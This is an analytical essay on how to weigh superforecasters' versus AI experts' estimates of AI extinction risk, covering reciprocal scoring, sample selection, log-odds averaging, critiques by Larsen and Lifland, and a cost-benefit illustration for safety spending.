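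The method matters more when FRI uses it to suggest whose beliefs deserve extra weight. The Forecasting Research Institute reported separate medians for the fifth of each group with the best reciprocal scores:

| Outcome by 2100 | All superforecasters | Best-scoring superforecasters (16) | All AI experts | Best-scoring AI experts (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |
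| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |

Among both superforecasters and experts, the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of risk. If people who are better at predicting others' views are also better at predicting events, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates. FRI considers this link plausible but says there is too little evidence to establish it for long-range forecasts.

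Participants don't have to agree with superforecasters to score well at predicting them. A worried participant could put the risk at 20%, correctly predict that superforecasters would say 0.38%, and get full marks. But an obvious objection is that the task is easier for people who think like superforecasters. People often use their own view as a guide to other people's, and that can help sceptics a great deal.

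Two participants might each assume that everyone agrees with them. One puts the risk of extinction at 20%, which is 19.6 points above the superforecasters' median and 17 points above the experts'. The other puts it at zero and misses by 0.4 and 3 points. If the XPT used squared gaps, as the 2021 study did, the first participant's total penalty would be more than 70 times larger, although both made the same mistake about other people. A score based on ratios would penalize the second participant more, because zero is infinitely far from any positive number on that scale. A link between high scores and low estimates could therefore come partly from the choice of scale.

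FRI's results allow a more direct test of whether superforecasters scored well because they could tell what any careful person would conclude. If so, they should have been better than experts at predicting both groups. They were better at predicting superforecasters, but only about as good as experts at predicting experts. FRI concedes that superforecasters may have an advantage because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. This makes it harder to accept FRI's other suggestion, that superforecasters may be less prone to groupthink than experts.

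The low estimates among the best-scoring experts are harder to explain by friendship with superforecasters. But sceptical experts could have predicted superforecasters well by assuming that superforecasters thought as they did, and five people are too few to settle the question. FRI could learn more by ranking participants only on how well they predicted the experts. If sceptics still ranked higher, neither familiarity with superforecasters nor similarity to them would explain it.

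In their 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call reciprocal scoring a "silver-standard" measure and say researchers should treat such measures warily. They would trust one only if it reduced random variation or bias, or helped predict real outcomes. Reciprocal scoring has helped predict real outcomes over a few weeks, but it cannot remove a bias shared by the whole panel, which is the kind of bias at issue in the selection argument.

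### Who took part and who stayed away

Recruitment could also explain part of the gap between the two groups. About 500 people applied to join the XPT, and research assistants judged which of them were experts. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and says they do not represent experts in general. Among the experts, 44% said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of superforecasters.

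Each kind of selection pushes the estimates in its own direction:

| Source of selection | Likely effect on the estimates | Likely effect on the measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters who thought the risks tiny stayed away | Superforecasters' median too high | Too narrow |
| Very worried experts were too busy to join | Experts' median too low | Too narrow |
| 42% of experts had attended an effective altruism meetup | Experts' median too high | Too wide |
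| Experts open to unorthodox ideas were likelier to join | Experts' median too high | Too wide |
| 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters dropped out | Small for the main medians | Small |

The first row is based on three superforecasters who declined to take part. They told Karger that they thought the experts were wrong, and that they wouldn't enjoy the exercise and would rather do crossword puzzles or read books. Adding three very low answers to the 88 superforecasters' forecasts would move the median by only one or two places in the ranking. Others may have stayed away for the same reason without saying so. If so, a complete sample of superforecasters would look even more sceptical. Critics could take these refusals as a sign of bias toward the status quo, but the three may also have considered the arguments and found them weak.

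Karger thinks the absence of very worried experts is a smaller concern, because the XPT experts' estimates resembled those in earlier surveys. This is only partly reassuring, because the earlier surveys could have the same fault if people who worry about AI are more likely to answer any survey about it.

Dropout did less damage than it might seem. FRI recruited 32 AI experts, and its median extinction forecast for 2100 includes 29 of them. About half of all experts left before the end, so the median evidently includes many who gave a forecast and then dropped out. The people who stayed barely changed their estimates. Karger thinks dropout is a serious problem mainly for measuring persuasion, because nobody knows how much the experts who left would have changed their forecasts if they had heard all the arguments. He expects they wouldn't have changed them much.

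The experts' ties to effective altruism probably matter most. Replacing the XPT experts' estimate of AI catastrophe with the 5% from LEAP's broader panel would shrink the gap with superforecasters from nearly sixfold to a little over twofold. The comparison is rough because LEAP asked its panel several years later and many of its experts don't specialise in AI.

A smaller gap between the experts and the superforecasters would leave the critics with less to explain. It wouldn't show that the superforecasters' estimate is right, because how FRI recruited its experts is not evidence about whether superforecasters tend to expect little change.

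### Karger on whom to trust

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Karger which group people should believe. He saw a case for trusting superforecasters because they have a record of calibrated forecasts, and a case for trusting experts if AI is changing so quickly that only people at the frontier can follow it. The XPT hadn't changed his own views on the risks much.

Karger advises trying both numbers. If a policy looks worthwhile whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%, the disagreement doesn't matter for that decision. If the answer changes, the person deciding should be less confident in it. His example was Matt Clancy's work on the returns to science, in which Clancy shows how the results depend on which group's forecasts one uses.

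Karger objects to averaging the two groups' estimates because that assumes the truth must lie between them. The simple average of 0.38% and 3% is 1.69%, and the geometric average, which treats ratios equally, is about 1.07%. But both estimates may be far too high, if nobody can tell a 1% risk from one in a million, or too low, if the XPT missed the people who understood the danger best.

On the XPT's settled questions, both groups expected too little progress in AI and too much in climate technology, so any average of their forecasts would have been wrong in the same direction.

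## How far the argument should lower trust in the estimates

If the selection argument is entirely right, superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk because tournaments had picked people who expect little change. That would explain the 0.38% estimate without showing whether it is too low, too high or correct.

### What explaining a belief can do

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief merely because of how people came to hold it. If a thermometer is stuck at 20°C, its reading is no evidence of the room's temperature, but the room may still be at 20°C. Discovering the fault gives no reason to think the room is warmer.

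How much a forecast should change a reader's estimate depends on how much more likely forecasters are to give it when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a reader thinks the risk from AI is equally likely to be 0.4% or 10%, which averages to 5.2%, and then hears that superforecasters put the risk below 1%.

- If superforecasters would say this nine times in ten when the risk is 0.4%, and once in ten when it is 10%, the reader's estimate should fall to about 1.4%.
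- If a moderate habit would make them say it six times in ten even when the risk is 10%, the estimate should fall only to 4.2%.
- If they would say it nine times in ten in both cases, the estimate should stay at 5.2%.

A stronger status quo bias never raises the reader's estimate above 5.2%. That would require superforecasters to be more likely to give a low estimate when the risk is high than when it is low, which hardly anyone believes.

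The habit of favouring the status quo probably isn't absolute, because the sceptics in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* were willing to change their views after real-world demonstrations of danger.

Forecasts of AI progress show that the reason someone holds a belief can be a misleading guide to whether it is accurate. The leaders of AI companies have an obvious motive to exaggerate, yet Todd found that they were only a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, while most other people underestimated the pace of progress. A reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. A reader who dismissed their forecasts because of the motive would have ignored some of the better ones available.

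### A reader who starts at 5%

A reader can give superforecasters more or less weight by averaging in log-odds. The odds of a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. On this scale, going from 0.1% to 1% is about as large a move as going from 1% to 10%, which suits small probabilities. If superforecasters get a weight of *w*, then

new log-odds = (1 − *w*) × reader's log-odds + *w* × superforecasters' log-odds

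A probability of 5% has log-odds of −2.94, and 0.38% has log-odds of −5.57. A reader who weights the two equally gets average log-odds of −4.26, or a probability of 1.4%. The table also includes two other readers.

| Reader's own estimate | Superforecasters get half the weight | They get a fifth | They get none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.13% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 3.0% | 5% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 25% | 50% |

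Readers who discount the superforecasters' estimates move back towards the ones they started with. The reader who started at 0.1% would then lower their estimate of AI risk, so the selection argument doesn't always favour people who are worried. One commenter on the 2023 adversarial collaboration thought that XPT forecasters had overestimated the risk of extinction from nuclear war by a factor of at least a million, and so put little trust in their AI forecasts too.

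The starting estimate has to be one that superforecasters haven't already influenced. Someone who reached 5% by giving the superforecasters' estimate half the weight must have started at about 42%, and should return to 42% after deciding to ignore them. Few people can separate their own view from what they have read that precisely.

The method of averaging also matters. Giving superforecasters half the weight in a simple average of 5% and 0.38% yields 2.7%, about the same as giving them a fifth of the weight when averaging log-odds.

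### What it would take to go higher

The selection argument could justify an estimate above the reader's own only if someone measured the superforecasters' bias and found that their estimates were too low. The bias would also have to be large. If superforecasters understate the odds threefold, correcting for it raises their estimate from 0.38% to 1.1%, which is still a reason for a reader who starts at 5% to go lower. The corrected figure passes 5% only if they understate the odds about fourteenfold. With a bias of that size, events to which they give a 5% chance would happen 42% of the time. For a reader who starts at 1%, the corrected figure would be higher than the reader's own if superforecasters understated the odds by more than about 2.6 times.

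Superforecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are in the direction the argument predicts, but nobody can use them to calculate how much to adjust the extinction estimates. A useful test would use questions about AI's effects on the world, such as accidents, deaths and government responses. The organisers would have to set the questions in advance and word each one so that "yes" means a change. They could then compare the average forecast with the share of those changes that occurred.

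A fourteenfold bias would be fairly easy to detect this way. Among 20 independent events that superforecasters put at 5%, one should happen if they are well calibrated and about eight if they are that biased. Detecting a threefold bias would take many more questions, and AI events are often not independent. Applying even a clear result to an event that superforecasters put at 0.38% would require extrapolating far below 5%.

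Showing that tournaments cause the bias would also require comparing superforecasters with people who know as much about AI but were not selected through tournaments. If those people made the same errors, the correction would still be justified, but the selection argument would not explain the errors.

AI forecasting systems could make some of this research cheaper. They now match the best people on traditional questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that researchers need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. A developer could build several hundred versions of a system, keep the 2% that score best on short-term questions, and see whether those versions give lower probabilities to large changes than the rest. This would directly test whether selection produces this tendency, at least in AI systems.

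### Whether worried experts deserve the same discount

People who work on AI safety are also a selected group, and their selection is more closely tied to the belief in dispute. Many of them entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious. Tournaments selected superforecasters for their accuracy on other subjects, so any influence on their views about AI was incidental.

If 1,000 people read the arguments for AI risk and everyone who finds them convincing takes a job in the field, a survey of the field will find that nearly everyone is worried, whether the arguments convinced 300 people or only 30. The number of people convinced would be some evidence about the strength of the arguments, but the survey doesn't measure it.

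Although the experts joined the field because of the arguments, they may have judged those arguments correctly, and they have usually studied them for longer than anyone else. They also see how current AI systems misbehave, though this gives them no feedback on their estimates of extinction risk.

Sempere raised the same selection effect in a reply to Dickens's *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk* (2025), suggesting that people with very low estimates may simply "disagree with the frame". Dickens had suspected that such people don't understand the AI alignment problem, though he wondered whether this suspicion was itself biased. He normally adopts Metaculus's forecasts, but he found no collection of forecasts on existential risk that seemed reliable. He therefore kept his own estimate of a 50% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, while calling his numbers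 "poorly-thought-out".

Surveying AI experts outside the safety field should reduce selection for people already worried about AI, but it doesn't necessarily produce more careful answers. A 2023 survey that Dickens cites found a median estimate of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. The median rose to 10% when the question specified that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI, even though the second outcome is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely.

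There is also no single expert view to adopt. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 25% estimate of extinction within a few decades with its expert panel's 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. Extinction is a narrower outcome than catastrophe, so the disagreement is wider than the gap between those two numbers.

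Applying the discount to only one group can change the answer. Suppose a reader whose own estimate is 1% averages it with the superforecasters' 0.38% and the XPT experts' 3%, giving each equal weight in log-odds. The result is about 1%. If the reader drops only the superforecasters, it rises to 1.7%, and if they drop the experts as well, it returns to 1%. The reader can defend 1.7% only with some reason to trust the experts, and a flaw in how tournaments chose superforecasters doesn't provide one.

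### Larsen's case for ignoring superforecasters

Thomas Larsen makes the most direct argument for giving superforecasters no weight. In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen (2022) argues that their views on AI should produce "basically no update". According to Longterm Wiki, he founded the AI Futures Project with Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo. The project is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. The citation uses the year Larsen opened the page, in November 2022, but he kept adding to it, and this comment must be later because it discusses a forecasting contest called AI 2025.

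Larsen gives four grounds for deferring to someone and thinks that superforecasters fail on all of them:

| Ground for deferring | Why Larsen thinks it fails |
|---|---|
| A visibly good record in exactly this field | Superforecasters have greatly underestimated AI progress |
| Strong selection for true beliefs in the field, as with mathematicians | Selection of superforecasters is much weaker, and their poor record on AI outweighs it |
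| Consistently correct arguments | The ones he has met know little about AI and rely on base rates |
| Much greater intelligence, along with honesty | They are no more exceptional than people with a perfect score on a US college admissions test |

The complaint about superforecasters' record has the most support, though Larsen acknowledges its gaps. In the AI 2025 contest, all the leading entrants he recognised seemed to be specialists in AI risk, but he was more likely to recognise such specialists, and he didn't know whether any superforecasters had entered. He also doubted that superforecasters could predict real-world effects such as revenue, but he knew of no systematic forecasts of these. LEAP's superforecasters did underestimate the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but by much less than they underestimated benchmark results.

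Larsen bases his judgement of the superforecasters' arguments on a few conversations. Lifland pointed out that Good Judgment had published 17 superforecasters' reviews of Carlsmith's report. Larsen had not yet looked at the reviews, and when he did, something in the answers about high-impact AI failures struck him as "obviously crazy".

Even if all four objections are right, they don't justify "basically no update." Larsen's grounds are reasons to defer heavily, as a patient might to a surgeon. Someone who meets none of them can still deserve a little weight, and giving superforecasters only a fifth of the weight lowers the reader's estimate from 5% to 3%. Making no change at all would be justified only if their opinions were unrelated to the truth, or if the reader already knew everything that led to them.

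Larsen also thinks people should defer less because groups reason better when their members think for themselves. If everyone adjusts to everyone else, new ideas become rarer and one person's mistake can spread to many. This is a good reason for people to argue from their own views in public, but it matters much less to someone privately choosing the most accurate estimate.

### Whether the subject matters more than the horizon

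Lifland's contribution repeats parts of a comment he wrote in March 2024. He has one of the strongest forecasting records, and he thinks people overrate superforecasters. In his view, the selection process mostly picks people with intelligence, open-mindedness and a feel for probabilities from the few who make 100 forecasts on Good Judgment's public site. He guesses that 30% to 60% of full-time AI safety staff could qualify if they put in the time.

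Critics usually say that superforecasters are good at short-term questions and that AI extinction is a long-term one. Lifland thinks it matters more how complex a question is and how much it depends on specialist knowledge. Choosing the best chess move is a kind of forecast, and nobody would prefer a superforecaster to a grandmaster for it. Deciding whether to fund an organisation also requires forecasting results, and he expects experienced grantmakers to do this much better than superforecasters. Geopolitics is at the other end of the range, and Lifland says it is very unclear where long-term AI forecasts belong.

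If he is right, the problem can be partly fixed, because superforecasters could learn about AI, even though forecasts about 2100 can't be checked until then. The evidence so far is mixed. Experts beat superforecasters on the XPT's AI benchmarks but not across all its settled questions. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, those whom Good Judgment listed as AI experts gave estimates as low as the others did.

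Lifland also says that he twice recorded in advance that superforecasters' combined forecasts looked wrong, and that he was right both times. In one case, some weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they gave an 84% chance that it would not happen and he gave 55%. Two cases that a critic picked can't establish a bias, but writing down disagreements beforehand is the right way to look for one.

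### Circular arguments and private judgement

Noah Birnbaum, who generally favours deferring to superforecasters, replied to Larsen in the same thread. He accepted that the benchmark errors count against superforecasters but thought Larsen's reason for dismissing their base rates was circular. Larsen dismisses the base rates because his own model treats superintelligent AI as an exception. Superforecasters reject that model, so Larsen is using the disputed view to decide whether to take its opponents seriously.

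Larsen replied that he doesn't reject base rates. He thinks the choice is which one to use, and that AI is more like a new, smarter species than an ordinary technology. He also said that it is legitimate to decide whether to trust people by judging their arguments for oneself, and that only one of his four grounds relied on doing so.

Readers who trust superforecasters' estimates less because the arguments behind them seem bad can fairly be accused of circularity, since they are mostly learning that they disagree with the superforecasters. That objection doesn't apply to readers who point to the superforecasters' record, because anyone can compare a forecast of a test score with the result.

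Birnbaum's other objection is harder to answer. AI risk depends on technical progress, regulation and how quickly companies adopt the technology, and nobody has a proven record in all three. Birnbaum thinks the lack of clear experts justifies relying somewhat more on one's own view, but that people greatly overdo this, because the conditions that make experts unreliable make private judgement unreliable too.

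In the log-odds example, giving superforecasters less weight automatically gives the reader's own estimate more. The reader returns to 5%, but that estimate is no better supported than before, and the reader should be ready to abandon it if they hear a good argument against it. Birnbaum suggests arguing from one's own model while acting at least partly on the outside view.

He also asked for someone to work out how much trust the benchmark errors should shift. A rough attempt starts with equal trust in superforecasters and AI experts, and treats the benchmark results as a single surprise that was up to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts. That gives the experts 80% of the trust on benchmark questions. If there is a one in four chance that skill at forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting extinction, the experts' share on extinction rises from 50% to about 58%. With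 those weights, the log-odds average of 0.38% and 3% rises from 1.07% to 1.25%. If the skill carries over completely, the average is still only 2%.

### When the number changes a decision

Trying both 0.3% and 3%, as Karger advises, can make it unnecessary to settle some of this dispute, but not in his own example, Clancy's work on the returns to science. Clancy weighs the benefits of faster research against the danger that new knowledge leads to biological catastrophes, and a funder who relies on this work must decide how much to trust each group.

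A similar check is possible for AI. Suppose a safety programme would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction by 2100, which superforecasters put at 0.38% and experts at 3%. With eight billion people alive, the programme would prevent about 300,000 expected deaths on the superforecasters' estimate and 2.4 million on the experts'. If a government will pay $10 million to prevent one death, roughly the figure US regulators use, the programme is worth up to $3 trillion on the lower estimate and $24 trillion on the higher one.

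A $500 billion programme is worth its cost on either estimate, while a $10 trillion programme is worth it only on the experts' estimate. This calculation leaves out future generations, which would raise the limits on worthwhile spending, and any delay to useful technology, which would lower them.

The programme's effectiveness is at least as uncertain as the risk. If it removed only one ten-thousandth of the risk, the limits would fall to $30 billion and $240 billion, and the case for a $100 billion programme would depend on whose estimate the government trusts. A median offers little help with that choice. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that policymakers find it harder to rely on a "black box number" from people recruited online than on analysts who explain the mechanisms. The main disagreement in the Carlsmith reviews was over whether people would contain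 a dangerous AI before the harm spread, so a government in this position could begin by asking what its own agencies would do to contain one.
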